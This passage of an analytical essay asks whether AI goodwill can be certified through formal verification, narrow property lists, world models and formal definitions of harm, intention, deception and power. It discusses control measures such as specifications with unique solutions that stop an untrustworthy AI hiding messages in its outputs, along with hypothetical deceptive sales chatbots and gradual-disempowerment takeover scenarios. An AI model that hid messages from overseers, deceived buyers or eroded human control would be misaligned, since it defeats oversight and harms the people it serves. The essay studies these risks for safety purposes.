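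Rice's theorem covers only properties that depend on what a program computes. If one of two programs with identical outputs has goodwill in its full sense and the other does not, then goodwill is not such a property, and the theorem does not apply to it. It may still be undecidable, because questions about the internal workings of unrestricted programs can be undecidable too. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, develops a different formalism and also concludes that Rice's theorem cannot settle in general whether one can decide that a machine is moral or contained.

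### The argument that alignment is a relation

A commenter on *Returning to ARC* raises a more interesting objection to Christiano's plan, which is to explain how a network behaves in training, predict from the explanation how it will behave elsewhere, and use the predictions to define a better training objective. The commenter argues that alignment is a relation between a model, some people, what those people meant, the context, and what happens in the world as a result. Following an instruction to the letter may be good service in one setting and negligence or manipulation in another. To judge whether an employee acted as a manager intended, one needs to know the purpose of the request, whether the manager was mistaken, who else was affected, and whether there was time to ask. Such facts are in neither the instruction nor the network's weights, so the commenter concludes that even a complete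 explanation of the weights would not show whether the model is aligned.

The premise is correct, but the conclusion needs more than the premise. Nothing about the steel in a bridge settles whether the bridge is strong enough, because that also depends on the traffic. Engineers deal with this by stating a load, and then certify the bridge for that load. A specification for an AI system can do likewise by including a model of the surroundings. Let W be a program that receives the AI's actions and returns the situations that follow, including what people say and do. Running the network M together with W produces a history h(M, W), and a test C can judge the whole history instead of a single output. The quantity to estimate becomes

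E[C(h(M, W))].

Once someone fixes W and C, the weights of M determine this number, and one could in principle use an explanation to estimate it. In the forbidden string case, the distribution D was already a small model of the surroundings, because it described which messages customers send.

But a certificate of this kind is only as reliable as W, and W has to represent people, who are much harder to model than traffic. It must also cover how the system's own actions alter later situations, a difficulty the commenter raises. A developer could rely less on any one model by requiring the property to hold for every W in some large class. This would come closer to Pettit's idea of care that survives changes of circumstance. If the class is too large, though, it will include surroundings in which the system cannot find out what people need, and no system could pass.

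Goodwill is also less relational than alignment with someone's intentions, because much of it lies in the agent. The doctor whose patient had an unknown allergy still had goodwill despite the bad outcome, and Aristotle's well-wisher can have it towards people who do not know he exists. But goodwill is still partly relational. To say that an AI wants the good of human beings, we have to know that something inside it represents human beings and their good, and this depends partly on what that internal state corresponds to in the world. A model of the AI's surroundings can supply the part of this correspondence that lies outside the AI.

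The commenter also argues that a network's computation contains countless distinctions, and that a complete explanation does not show which of them matter to people. W does not solve this, because a complete model of the world would not show it either. Suppose a system gradually changes what people want until they are delighted with whatever it does. W could represent every step accurately, but a person would still have to decide whether to judge the history by people's earlier wishes or their present ones, and that decision belongs in C. The commenter doubts that "what the manager wanted" is a coherent thing to formalise in general. If that is right, the obstacle is in the concept, and better mathematics for analysing networks will not remove it.

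The commenter accepts that mechanistic explanations could give strong assurance about more limited relations, such as whether a system used data without permission or took an irreversible step without asking. For these relations, W can be little more than a list of permissions and a record of who agreed to what.

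## Proposals to replace goodwill with many narrow properties

If nobody can state goodwill as one precise property, a developer might instead certify a long list of simpler ones, such as that the model never prints a particular string, never opens a particular valve without permission, and never orders a certain chemical. What this would achieve depends on how L, the statement that the system has every property on the list, is logically related to G, the statement that the system has goodwill.

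- The list is equivalent to goodwill if L holds exactly when G does.
- It is sufficient for goodwill if L implies G.
- It is necessary for goodwill if G implies L.
- It is sufficient only for a weaker goal if L implies something less than G, such as "the system does not kill everyone".

These can overlap. A list might be necessary for goodwill and also sufficient for avoiding a catastrophe.

A certificate for the list could replace a certificate of goodwill only if the listed properties were equivalent to goodwill or sufficient for it. Properties that output tests can check are neither, if goodwill means wanting people's good for their own sake. The two programs in the previous section give identical outputs, so they get the same result on every output test, yet at most one of them has goodwill. A sufficient list would therefore need at least one item about what goes on inside the model.

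Necessary conditions for goodwill are easier to find than sufficient ones, but certifying them doesn't by itself certify goodwill. A system that fails a necessary condition lacks goodwill, but a system that meets it may lack goodwill too, as a pocket calculator does even though it has never threatened anyone or ordered a chemical. Adding more necessary conditions doesn't necessarily change this. Several can be jointly sufficient, as "unmarried" and "man" are for "bachelor", but showing this takes an argument separate from the certificates for each condition.

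Passing a list of narrow properties can still be evidence of goodwill. Suppose we think a system has a 10% chance of having goodwill, and every system with goodwill would pass. If 90% of systems without goodwill would pass too, a pass raises the chance only to 11%. If just 1% of them would pass, it rises to 92%. If the developer trained the system to pass, the first case is probably much closer to the truth.

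### The deontic sufficiency hypothesis

David Dalrymple (davidad) based a research plan on the fourth relation. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a draft from December 2022, he proposed that people could avoid the worst outcomes from AI without first formalising everything they value. He calls this central claim the deontic sufficiency hypothesis, where "deontic" means concerned with duty and prohibition.

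The hypothesis concerns histories h in a world model, which is a formal description of how the world responds to what the AI does, like W in the previous section. It says that there are features f₁, …, fₙ, each of which gives every finite history a number no greater than 0, such that

P(existential safety | fᵢ(h) ≥ −δ for every i) is high for small δ,

and such that it is feasible to bring all the features to 0. Existential safety means, roughly, that humanity survives and does not permanently lose control of its future. Each clause carries some weight.

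"There exists" means that a suitable list can be found, but it does not supply one. The features must also be "human-understandable", because people have to judge whether the list is adequate. One possible objection is that nobody could read a formal text of the necessary length. davidad answers that the right concepts may be surprisingly compact, and that at least three people have reviewed every line of Google's codebase, which runs to billions of lines. He would also use AI assistants, but carefully, because their summaries are often untrue.

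The features apply to finite trajectories, so the list cannot contain an open-ended aim that one could wait forever to see fulfilled. The upper limit of 0 means a system gets no credit for doing better than required. If a feature measures the shortage of clean water, it equals 0 once everybody has enough, and a second reservoir would not raise the value further. A system therefore can't offset a violation of one feature by excelling at another, whereas a system maximising a total could.

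The next clause requires us to be "reasonably confident" that features near 0 imply a high probability of existential safety. This confidence comes from human judgement about the list, not from the verifier, so a formally perfect list could still fail this requirement.

Finally, a score of 0 must be achievable with high probability, using technology that science makes accessible. This excludes lists that are safe only because no system could satisfy them. For example, "Nobody ever dies" would protect humanity very well if it were possible. A footnote to the draft relaxes the requirement further, so that for an initial period the scoring would count only the difference that the AI's own actions make to the features.

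The plan depends on three more hypotheses. People must be able to train a sufficiently accurate world model that human experts fully understand. An algorithm must be able to check policies against the model and the list, using AI to speed up the check without letting the AI affect whether the answer is correct. And it must be possible to limit how far ahead the system plans, so that it doesn't lock in its own arrangements.

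According to *Safety First*, a collection of statements about the plan that Dalrymple did not review, he places the desired property Q between two others:

all principles that humanity's extrapolated volition would endorse ⇒ Q ⇒ don't kill everyone.

"Extrapolated volition" is what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Q is necessary for the ideal and sufficient for survival. He expects Q to be a conjunction of many properties that limit the most important bad things and guarantee a minimum of good ones, such as enough resources for everyone to keep their previous standard of living. He compares it to law, which has reduced bad things overall by setting clear limits on some of them.

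*Safety First* also draws an analogy to hearing protection. Someone who knows nothing about music can protect their hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels, because physiologists know how hearing damage depends on loudness. Nobody yet knows which quantity plays the same role for existential safety.

Dalrymple's favourite candidate is boundaries. The formal tool is the Markov blanket, a set of variables B that screens off an inside I from an outside E, so that

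P(I | B, E) = P(I | B).

A person's skin and sense organs are a rough example of such a boundary, since the outside world affects the organs inside only through them. The AI would have to keep these boundaries intact. *Safety First* reports that Dalrymple thinks this could protect people from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, which develops inside the boundary, so an AI would have to cross it to intervene. A doctor with goodwill would want to treat the tumour. In a comment on *Boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality*, Dalrymple called this approach his current best hope for deontic sufficiency and remarked that it could work without AI systems ever valuing humans as ends in themselves. By Aristotle's test, the approach therefore gives up on goodwill and requires only protection.

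It is unclear how long the protection must last. *Safety First* reports optimism about requirements that would ensure safety for a few weeks until something better is available, but warns that relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky. Yet the 2022 draft suggests that the founding coalition might let the top-level policy run for decades. A list of properties that is adequate for weeks may well be inadequate for decades, because the system would change the world that the list describes.

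### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, turned this line of thought into a general framework. A system in their sense has three components besides the AI. A world model describes how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification says which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. In the simplest case, with S for the acceptable histories and 𝒲 for a set of world models, the guarantee is

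P(h(M, W) ∈ S) ≥ 1 − ε, for every W in 𝒲.

The specification should encode the risks that society is willing to accept, ideally after collective deliberation.

The framework has six levels of world model. Level 0 has none, level 1 uses a black-box simulator, level 3 uses causal models that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 uses models proved to be sound simplifications of physics. Level 5 also has no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world. The ban on the string "I want to kill you" fits level 5, because whether an output contains the string depends only on the output. That is a large part of what makes the property narrow.

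Specifications can be ranked in eight levels by how much safety each would give if it worked. Level 0 is no specification, level 1 is a pool of human judges, and level 2 is a set of rules in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets. Level 3 consists of hand-written formal specifications of limited properties, including lists of narrow properties. Level 4 uses logic at the top but lets neural networks supply the meaning of human concepts. At level 5, an AI writes the parts and people audit them. Level 6 is hand-written, like level 3, but comprehensive. Level 7 encodes everything that people might want in all contexts. A specification of goodwill would need much of what level 7 encodes, since it has to define what is good for people.

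The paper acknowledges that the difficulty grows quickly. One example is the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it, so the world model would have to be very detailed. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but that would need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network. Under either requirement, "harm" is vague, since people disagree about borderline cases.

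Dalrymple and colleagues observe that including people in a world model raises a problem, because an accurate and readable model of human behaviour would itself amount to a general AI. To avoid this, they propose listing a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the guarantee to hold for all of them. To allow for error, they show that if the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each of n steps, a proven guarantee holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million, that minimum is about 99% over 10,000 steps and 37% over a million.

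#### Critics and replies

Andrew Dickson doubts that such guarantees are available for anything that matters. His leading example in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* is the Perseverance rover. Engineers used a formal tool to show that bugs in the landing software's own code would not make it fail, but this did not prove that the rover would land safely. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so even flawless verification would leave the other 80%.

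Dickson thinks the threats that worry people most are far harder to model. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single minimal cell, which was close to the limit of what was possible. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Data about starting conditions are also scarce. A multi-year project at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Dickson expects AI to help with proving theorems sooner than with modelling and specification, where most of the difficulty lies. He also points out that a customer who receives a proof about a chatbot can't check that they are talking to the chatbot the proof describes.

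His discussion of misinformation is the most relevant to goodwill. The developer of a world model can't know whether a chatbot's answer will end up in a private email or a political speech, so they can't know whose minds to model. It is also unclear what to count as misinformation, and better simulation would not settle this, since a genuine photograph can mislead people when somebody shows it out of context.

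Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar complaint in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says some proposals require biological models that would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He welcomes formally verified software but says it can't replace work on AI safety, partly because an AI restricted to producing it could not compete with more general systems.

Some of the replies correct Dickson's account of the proposal. He wrongly says that its advocates expect failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe answers that the specification may itself contain probabilities, and the 2024 paper allows for an upper bound on the probability of harm in place of an absolute proof.

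Another commenter accuses Dickson of attacking a straw man, since nobody proposed to prove an arbitrary DNA sequence harmless by simulating human bodies. According to the commenter, the proposal was to check narrower questions, such as whether a synthesis machine can make any of certain known pathogens. This is a fair defence of verification, but it replaces the broad property with a narrow one. A machine that cannot make any listed pathogen might still make an unlisted one. Dickson's objection to certifying "harmless" therefore still stands, though the narrow certificate is surely worth having.

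Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, writes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the approach is meant for AI systems so capable that talking to them directly may no longer be safe, because they might model and exploit human psychology. A critic commenting on the post asks how anyone would specify that an AI must not exploit human psychology. If the answer is to use such systems only for tasks whose solutions can be formally checked, the critic asks what fraction of economically valuable work that would cover.

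#### Dalrymple in 2026

Dalrymple later estimated, in a July 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, that roughly 5 to 12% of GDP comes from tasks for which one could write a specification with a unique solution. His example is the design of a protective mask of a given cost, weight and efficiency. Many designs would qualify, so an untrustworthy AI could hide a message in the one it chose. The specification therefore adds perhaps 50 ranked tiebreakers, such as the smoothest possible surface, so that only one design is left. The AI must then prove that its answer is the best one, and its only remaining choice is whether to answer.

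Each tiebreaker is a narrow property meant to remove the AI's discretion, and most of them concern things nobody cares about. In the interview, Dalrymple describes verification as a way of narrowing capabilities. For example, a proof that a factory's robots make only masks also shows that they do not make drones. Goodwill is a virtue in how an AI uses its discretion, so this method makes goodwill unnecessary for the tasks it covers and does not help with other tasks.

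He still believes the programme is technically possible, though in July 2026 world modelling was mostly theory and the first useful tools were due at the end of 2027. From 2022 to 2025 he assumed that every developer with enough computing power to be dangerous would agree to use AI only in this way, but he no longer thinks such an agreement is feasible. He now hopes that many AI systems will be well aligned and will use proofs to cooperate against those that are not. Others at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency continue his former programme and are building proof tools for well-aligned systems.

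He has therefore returned to something like goodwill. Before he turned to formal methods, he spent some years as a philosophy researcher at Oxford, looking for a loss function (a score that training can push a model to improve) for wisdom, and he says he did not find one. He now thinks that recent models are becoming wise anyway, and in the interview he puts the probability of doom at less than 5%. He admits that he gives the published evidence for this less weight than his own impressions of the models, which other people can't inspect. His change of mind is therefore weak evidence that models have goodwill, but it does show that the best-known advocate of replacing goodwill with a specification no longer relies on the replacement.

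### Candidate items for the list

A list could include properties such as "never harms anyone" or "never deceives anyone", which would cover far more than properties about particular strings or valves. Several researchers have given exact definitions of harm, intention, deception and power, which are slightly simplified below.

#### Harm

Jonathan Richens, Rory Beard and Jacquelyn Thompson, in *Counterfactual harm* (2022), measure harm as a shortfall against what would have happened under a default action. Suppose an agent does a in circumstances x, and the outcome is y. With ā for the default action and U for how well things go for the person affected, the harm is

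h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)},

where the sum runs over the outcomes y* that the default might have produced.

In a hypothetical disease, half of patients recover without treatment. Drug A cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% recover. Drug B has the same recovery rate, but it cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergy. Half of the patients it kills would have recovered untreated, so drug B harms 10% of patients, while drug A harms none. Recovery statistics alone could not reveal this difference, because the definition of harm depends on what would have happened to the same patient without the drug.

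Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern take a different starting point in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022). They use a default level of welfare d instead of a default action. An action x that leads to outcome o harms someone if

u(o) < d, and x rather than some alternative x′ caused o rather than some o′ with u(o) < u(o′).

Suppose a friend considers giving you a spare concert ticket but sells it instead. You are worse off than you might have been, but if d is the value of an ordinary evening at home, you haven't fallen below d, so the friend hasn't harmed you. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Halpern also co-wrote, discusses using a similar definition in specifications.

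Somebody must supply the default by hand, along with the welfare function U and a causal model for working out what would have happened otherwise. The choice of default can decide the result. A lifeguard who watches a swimmer drown has done no harm if the default is doing nothing, but has done harm if the default is attempting a rescue. In a drug trial that measures only survival, these inputs are manageable and the property is fairly narrow. But for a chatbot that talks to people about their marriages, U has to be an account of what is good for them, which was the hardest part of goodwill to specify.

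"Never harms anyone" is not even a necessary condition for goodwill. The doctor in the previous section had goodwill but still harmed the patient, who died of an unknown allergy.

#### Intention

One might therefore prefer to ban only intended harm. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner define intention by asking whether the agent would still have a reason to act if the effect were guaranteed. An agent that does a intends to affect a set of outcomes O if

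EU(a) ≤ EU(a′ with O held at the values a would give it), for some alternative a′,

and no smaller set of outcomes would do. EU is the agent's own expected utility.

Suppose a delivery robot gets 10 points for arriving on time and loses 1 point for energy on any route. It drives across a flower bed, arrives on time and scores 9. The path around the flower bed would have made it late, for a score of −1. If we guarantee that the parcel arrives on time on either route, the path around would also score 9, so the robot crossed the flower bed to be on time. If we instead guarantee only that somebody crushes the flowers, the path around would still score −1, so crushing the flowers was not part of the robot's purpose.

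Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues, in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), develop a related definition for an agent's whole policy and connect it to tests of behaviour. Both definitions require someone to supply the alternatives for comparison, a causal model and the agent's utility function. The robot's utility function was easy to supply because we made it up. Nobody wrote one for a large language model, which may not have a stable one.

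The property is precise but no longer narrow, because a test on a single output cannot show what the agent would have done if the effect had been guaranteed. It also misses an important danger, which is harm that the agent causes without intending it. The agent in the previous section that drained a town's reservoir to cool its computers did not intend the town to go without water, just as the robot did not intend to crush the flowers, so a certificate that the agent never intends harm would have been true.

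#### Deception

Ward and other colleagues use intention to define deception in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). A speaker S deceives a listener T about a statement φ if

1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
2. T believes φ, and φ is false,
3. S does not believe φ.

They read belief off behaviour. T believes φ if T acts as it would on seeing that φ is true, and would act differently on seeing that φ is false:

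D_T = D_T(φ true) ≠ D_T(φ false).

Suppose a sales chatbot has a record showing that a car was once in a crash. It tells a buyer that the car has never been in a crash, and the buyer pays full price. If the sale had been guaranteed, the chatbot would have had no reason to say this. All three conditions for deception hold. If its records had wrongly shown no crash, the third condition would fail, and the chatbot would have made an honest mistake. The chatbot could also truthfully say "there have been no crashes since 2023" and rely on the buyer to draw the wrong conclusion. That is also deception, so a test that looks for false sentences would miss some cases.

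To use the definition, someone has to choose which statements φ count and supply a model of how listeners decide. When the listeners are people, this is the model of human psychology that Ammann's critic asked for. The definition also counts a friend who hides the plans for your surprise party as deceiving you. Goodwill permits that, so "never deceives" is not necessary for goodwill either, though people may reasonably want it from an AI for other reasons.

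#### Human power

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham try to avoid saying what people want. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), they measure how many different goals a person could achieve. If V_h(s, g) is person h's chance of achieving goal g from situation s, given the person's own limitations and how others behave, then h's power is roughly

W_h(s) = log₂ Σ V_h(s, g)^ζ, summed over possible goals g, with ζ > 1.

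A person who can certainly reach any of four towns, each by its own road, has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of power. If three of the roads close, the person has log₂ 1 = 0 bits. The exponent ζ gives reliable options more weight. With ζ = 2, four roads that each work half the time add up to 4 × 0.5² = 1, so the person again has log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

Heitzig and Potham want an AI to increase a total of this kind over the long term, with extra weight for people who have little power. To turn the idea into a property for a list, one could instead require that nobody's power falls by more than a fixed amount:

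W_h(s_t) ≥ W_h(s₀) − δ, for every person h and time t.

Unlike a prohibition on harm, a requirement to leave people's options open would count against a guardian who locks up somebody's cigarettes, whether or not smoking is good for the owner. The requirement is closer to respect in Pettit's sense than to goodwill, because a system could leave people's options open without caring whether they used any of them.

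The modeller must still decide which goals count as possible, how to weigh reliability, and what to assume about how people will behave. If the possible goals include burgling a neighbour's house, a lock reduces the burglar's power while protecting the neighbour's. The formula is short, but evaluating it requires considering all the futures open to a person, so the property it defines is far from narrow.

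A neural network could learn what "harm" or "belief" refers to, as in level 4 of the framework, instead of people specifying it. The certificate would then depend on the network having learned the right concept.

### What a complete set of certificates would bound

Suppose a developer has chosen a list and certified every item. Let B be the event that the system commits a bad act in a given conversation, where "bad" has its full everyday meaning, and let Vᵢ be the event that it violates property i. Each certificate says that P(Vᵢ) ≤ pᵢ. A bad act either violates something on the list or violates nothing on it. Write g for the probability of the second case:

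g = P(B and none of V₁, …, Vₙ).

The probability of the first case is at most P(V₁ or … or Vₙ), and the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Therefore

P(B) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ + g.

This holds however the violations are correlated, so it doesn't need an independence assumption like the one that caused trouble in estimating rare outputs. Since g is part of P(B), we also have P(B) ≥ g, so better certificates cannot bring the risk below g.

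If 200 properties are each certified to fail with probability at most 10⁻⁹ per conversation, the probability that any of them fails is at most 2 × 10⁻⁷. Suppose the probability g that the system does something bad outside the list is 10⁻⁴, which is 500 times larger. A service with ten million conversations a day would then have at most about 2 a day in which the system violated the list, and about 1,000 in which it did something bad that was not on it.

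If the developer makes every certificate a thousand times stronger, the bound falls by only about a fifth of a percent, from 1.002 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.000002 × 10⁻⁴.

 

Adding one new property that covers half of the unlisted bad acts would lower the bound far more, to about 5.02 × 10⁻⁵, even after counting the new certificate's 10⁻⁹.

The estimates pᵢ might also be wrong. If one of the 200 were too low by a factor of a hundred million, as in the first section's example of correlated conditions, a probability estimated at 10⁻⁹ would really be 1 in 10.

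Long lists also require more explanation. One item might be that the model never stabs anyone, an example from Christiano's 2023 interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*. Two hundred such items might need 200 explanations, each about as large as the model, unless the explanations can share most of their parts. ARC would accept doubling the cost of training, but 200 separate explanations could increase it two-hundredfold.

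The larger problem is that no certificate covers g. To estimate g the same way as the pᵢ, the developer would need a precise test for B, and with such a test they could certify B directly and discard the list. Without one, the developer can ask people to judge samples. If the reviewers read 30,000 conversations and find no bad act, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that g is below about 10⁻⁴, provided that the reviewers would recognise a bad act and that future conversations resemble the sample. To lower that bound to the 2 × 10⁻⁷ of the certified part, the reviewers would have to read about 15 million conversations and still find no bad act.

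## Whether a list of narrow properties leaves gaps

A list's coverage gap is the set of cases that satisfy every property on the list but still lack what its writers wanted. Certificates do not reduce g, the risk from bad acts outside the list, so anyone who relies on a list needs another reason to think its coverage gap is small. Five arguments suggest that the gap is large for goodwill. They concern omitted values, combinations of acts, the nature of moral concepts, conflicts between duties, and failures to help.

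### Omitted values

The argument from omitted values comes from *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI alignment. Yudkowsky imagines an "Outcome Pump" that resets time until an outcome its owner has chosen occurs. The owner is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and his mother is inside. The device does not understand English, so he gives it her photograph and sets it to favour futures in which she is far from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If he had ruled out explosions, she might have fallen from a second-storey window and broken her neck.

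Yudkowsky's argument starts from the premise that people value many things, which do not reduce to a single one such as happiness. The owner cares whether his mother lives, whether she suffers burns or trauma, and what happens to the family dog. The second premise is that the device can reach far more futures than its owner can imagine, so the owner cannot know beforehand which of his values the request has to mention. The third is that a value left out of the request has no influence on which future the device selects. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". He thinks a full description of that morality would be finite but not small. In a preface from May 2024, he adds that the story concerns how much an AI's goals would have to contain, and does not show that an AI would fail to understand human values.

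*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about the same problem. A person cares about L attributes of the world, s₁, …, s_L, and their utility U(s) rises with each one. Scarce resources impose a constraint C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall. A robot receives a proxy for U that depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of those. The robot then raises the proxy as high as the constraint allows.

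If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

This need not be a disaster, because the floors may be tolerable. The main theorem says that for any incomplete proxy and any utility level u, however low, the robot eventually brings utility down to u or below, provided that an omitted attribute has a low enough floor. The theorem assumes that for every u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u is closed and bounded. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or has utility below u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that without this assumption, the result does not hold for some incomplete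 proxies.

For example, suppose a website owner cares equally about two attributes, advertising revenue a and user well-being w, so U = a + w. The constraint is a²/10 + w ≤ 10, with a ≥ 0, so each extra unit of revenue lowers the highest possible well-being by more than the last. The robot's proxy includes only revenue.

| Revenue a | Well-being w | Utility U |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
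| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 20 | −30 | −10 |
| 30 | −80 | −50 |

Utility rises until a = 5 and then falls, so an owner who checked early would see only improvement. If well-being cannot go below 0, the robot stops at a = 10 and the owner has lost only a little. If the floor is −80, the robot continues until utility reaches −50, and a lower floor would allow a worse result. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Optimising any two of them eventually makes the total worse than at the start.

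A proxy can also fail by including something it should not. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example where the proxy adds a small reward for a stage that is useful only as a step toward the real goal. Reaching the real goal gives a large reward M, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state, which lowers its average reward. Staying at the intermediate stage gives a higher average, M/20, so the agent never moves on. Writers of lists face a similar risk whenever they protect a means because it is easier to test for than the end, such as the number of hospital beds instead of health.

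The best reply is that a list sets limits, while the theorem is about a robot with an incomplete objective and no limits. If the website's list requires well-being of at least 7, the robot can raise revenue only to about 5.5, which gives a utility of about 12.5, almost the best possible. But a limit protects only the property it names. Suppose the owner also values privacy p, so that U = a + w + p, and the constraint is a²/10 + w + p ≤ 20. A robot that has to keep well-being at 7 can still raise revenue to 30 by letting privacy fall to −77, which brings total utility to −40.

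A catch-all item could protect values that nobody has thought of by requiring the system not to change anything the list doesn't mention. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that gains in a suitable proxy are real gains under this requirement, but they admit that it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. The catch-all is also a broad property, since checking it means comparing the whole state of the world before and after the system acts.

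Both Yudkowsky's story and the theorem assume very strong optimisation, and real systems may fall well short of it. The Outcome Pump only multiplies the odds of outcomes that were already possible. Suppose firefighters would bring the mother out one time in ten, and an explosion would throw her out one time in ten million. Even if the owner's settings favour the explosion by 99 to 1, because it would throw her further from the building, a rescue is still about 10,000 times more likely. Omitting a value is therefore less dangerous in a system that mostly does ordinary things, and the danger grows the harder developers train the system to raise a score.

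### Combinations of permitted acts

A narrow property applies to one output at a time, but harm can depend on many outputs together. A neighbourhood assistant might tell one caller that a family is away until Sunday and another where the family keeps its spare key. Each answer might pass every test on the list, yet together they let the callers burgle the house.

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that a process of this kind could happen to whole societies, with incremental AI development eroding human influence over the systems they depend on and leading to an existential catastrophe. They argue that current trends and incentives could be enough to cause this, without a single transformative advance or openly hostile AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies such a loss of control as unintentional, caused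 by many AI systems, and not defined by any single event. In the pathway it traces, AI systems displace people from paid work until many can no longer afford what they need to survive.

Suppose that each time people hand a task to an AI system, they give up 0.5% of the decisions they still make. They consent every time, and the list permits any delegation that has consent and removes less than 1%. After 1,000 delegations, the share of decisions that people still make is

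0.995^1,000 ≈ 0.0067,

or about 0.7%. The losses also become harder to notice. The first delegation removes 0.5% of all decisions, and the last removes about 0.003% of them. If a thousand companies supplied the systems, each could hold a correct certificate that its own system had complied with the list.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, says they share the assumption that technological progress continues without interruption. The delegation example similarly assumes that nobody takes a decision back. If people reclaimed 0.5% of the delegated decisions after each new delegation, their share of decisions would settle at about half. If they reclaimed 0.1%, it would be about a sixth. The danger therefore depends on how easily people can take decisions back. People who had lost their incomes to AI systems might have little power to do so.

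Adding a property of the whole course of events can answer this argument. For example, the property could require that people always make at least half of the decisions they made at the start, which would block the 139th delegation in the example. Formally, this is a simple safety property, like the condition on human power in the previous section.

A property that requires people to make a minimum share of decisions is narrow only when the decisions are easy to count. A bank can require its staff to approve at least half of its loans, and check this in its own records. For a society, the property is broad, because somebody would have to decide whether choosing lunch counts as much as declaring war, and whether a person who clicks "approve" on every recommendation has made a decision. The system would also need information about what everyone else had delegated.

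The reply also works only for combinations that somebody has foreseen. With 200 kinds of permitted act, there are 19,900 pairs and more than 1.3 million groups of three. Most are surely harmless, but nobody could review them all by hand.

### Concepts that no list captures

In *Virtue and Reason*, John McDowell (1979) gives a reason to doubt that anyone could write a complete list, even with unlimited time. His example is kindness, which is close to goodwill. A kind person can reliably tell when a situation calls for kindness. This takes more than attention to people's feelings, because sometimes the important fact is that somebody else has a right, so a kind person must also be fair. McDowell agrees with Aristotle that general rules about how to behave hold only for the most part. However subtle the code, applying it mechanically would seem wrong in some cases, even to an author who had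 not changed their mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) illustrates how much can depend on context with the fact that a remark would be funny, which can be a reason to make it, a reason not to, or no reason at all.

Some philosophers add that moral concepts are "shapeless", meaning that the actions to which such a concept correctly applies have nothing in common that anyone could state in non-moral terms. But narrow properties have to be stated in non-moral terms, because a simple fixed test cannot detect kindness as such. So if kindness is shapeless, no finite list of narrow properties picks out all and only the acts that are kind.

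Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith reply in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). People learn a word such as "kind" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new cases. They cannot have learned every case separately, so Jackson and his co-authors think they must have picked up a pattern. The pattern may be enormously complex, and it may be disjunctive. For example, every game might have at least one of the features F₁, F₂ and F₃, although no single feature belongs to all games. Tsu (2012) explains and criticises this argument in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*.

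Jackson and his co-authors also point out that our moral judgments closely follow the facts. We may judge an action wrong when we learn that it broke a promise, change our minds when we learn that it saved a life, and change them back when we learn that many more people died as a result. They find it incredible that we could use moral words so consistently if there were no pattern in the actions we apply them to.

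Tsu answers that nobody has produced the pattern, even for games. People may instead learn from typical examples, which would explain why they recognise a robin as a bird faster than they recognise a penguin as one. They may also group very different things under one word, as with "jade", which names two distinct minerals. On McDowell's view, our responses to kind acts may be what unites them. Someone who did not share our interests and ways of reacting could watch many kind acts and still fail to recognise the next one.

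The two sides disagree less about the points that matter for a certificate. Philosophers generally accept that two situations cannot differ morally without some non-moral difference, so a vast catalogue of non-moral circumstances could, in principle, match every moral verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers do not count such a catalogue as a set of moral principles, because it would be an enormous string of alternatives and would explain nothing. An estimator could use it anyway, but people could not read it to check that it was right. Even if Jackson and his co-authors are correct, they have shown only that a specification exists. A network might learn the pattern from examples as people do, but developers would then be relying on the network's learned judgment instead of a list.

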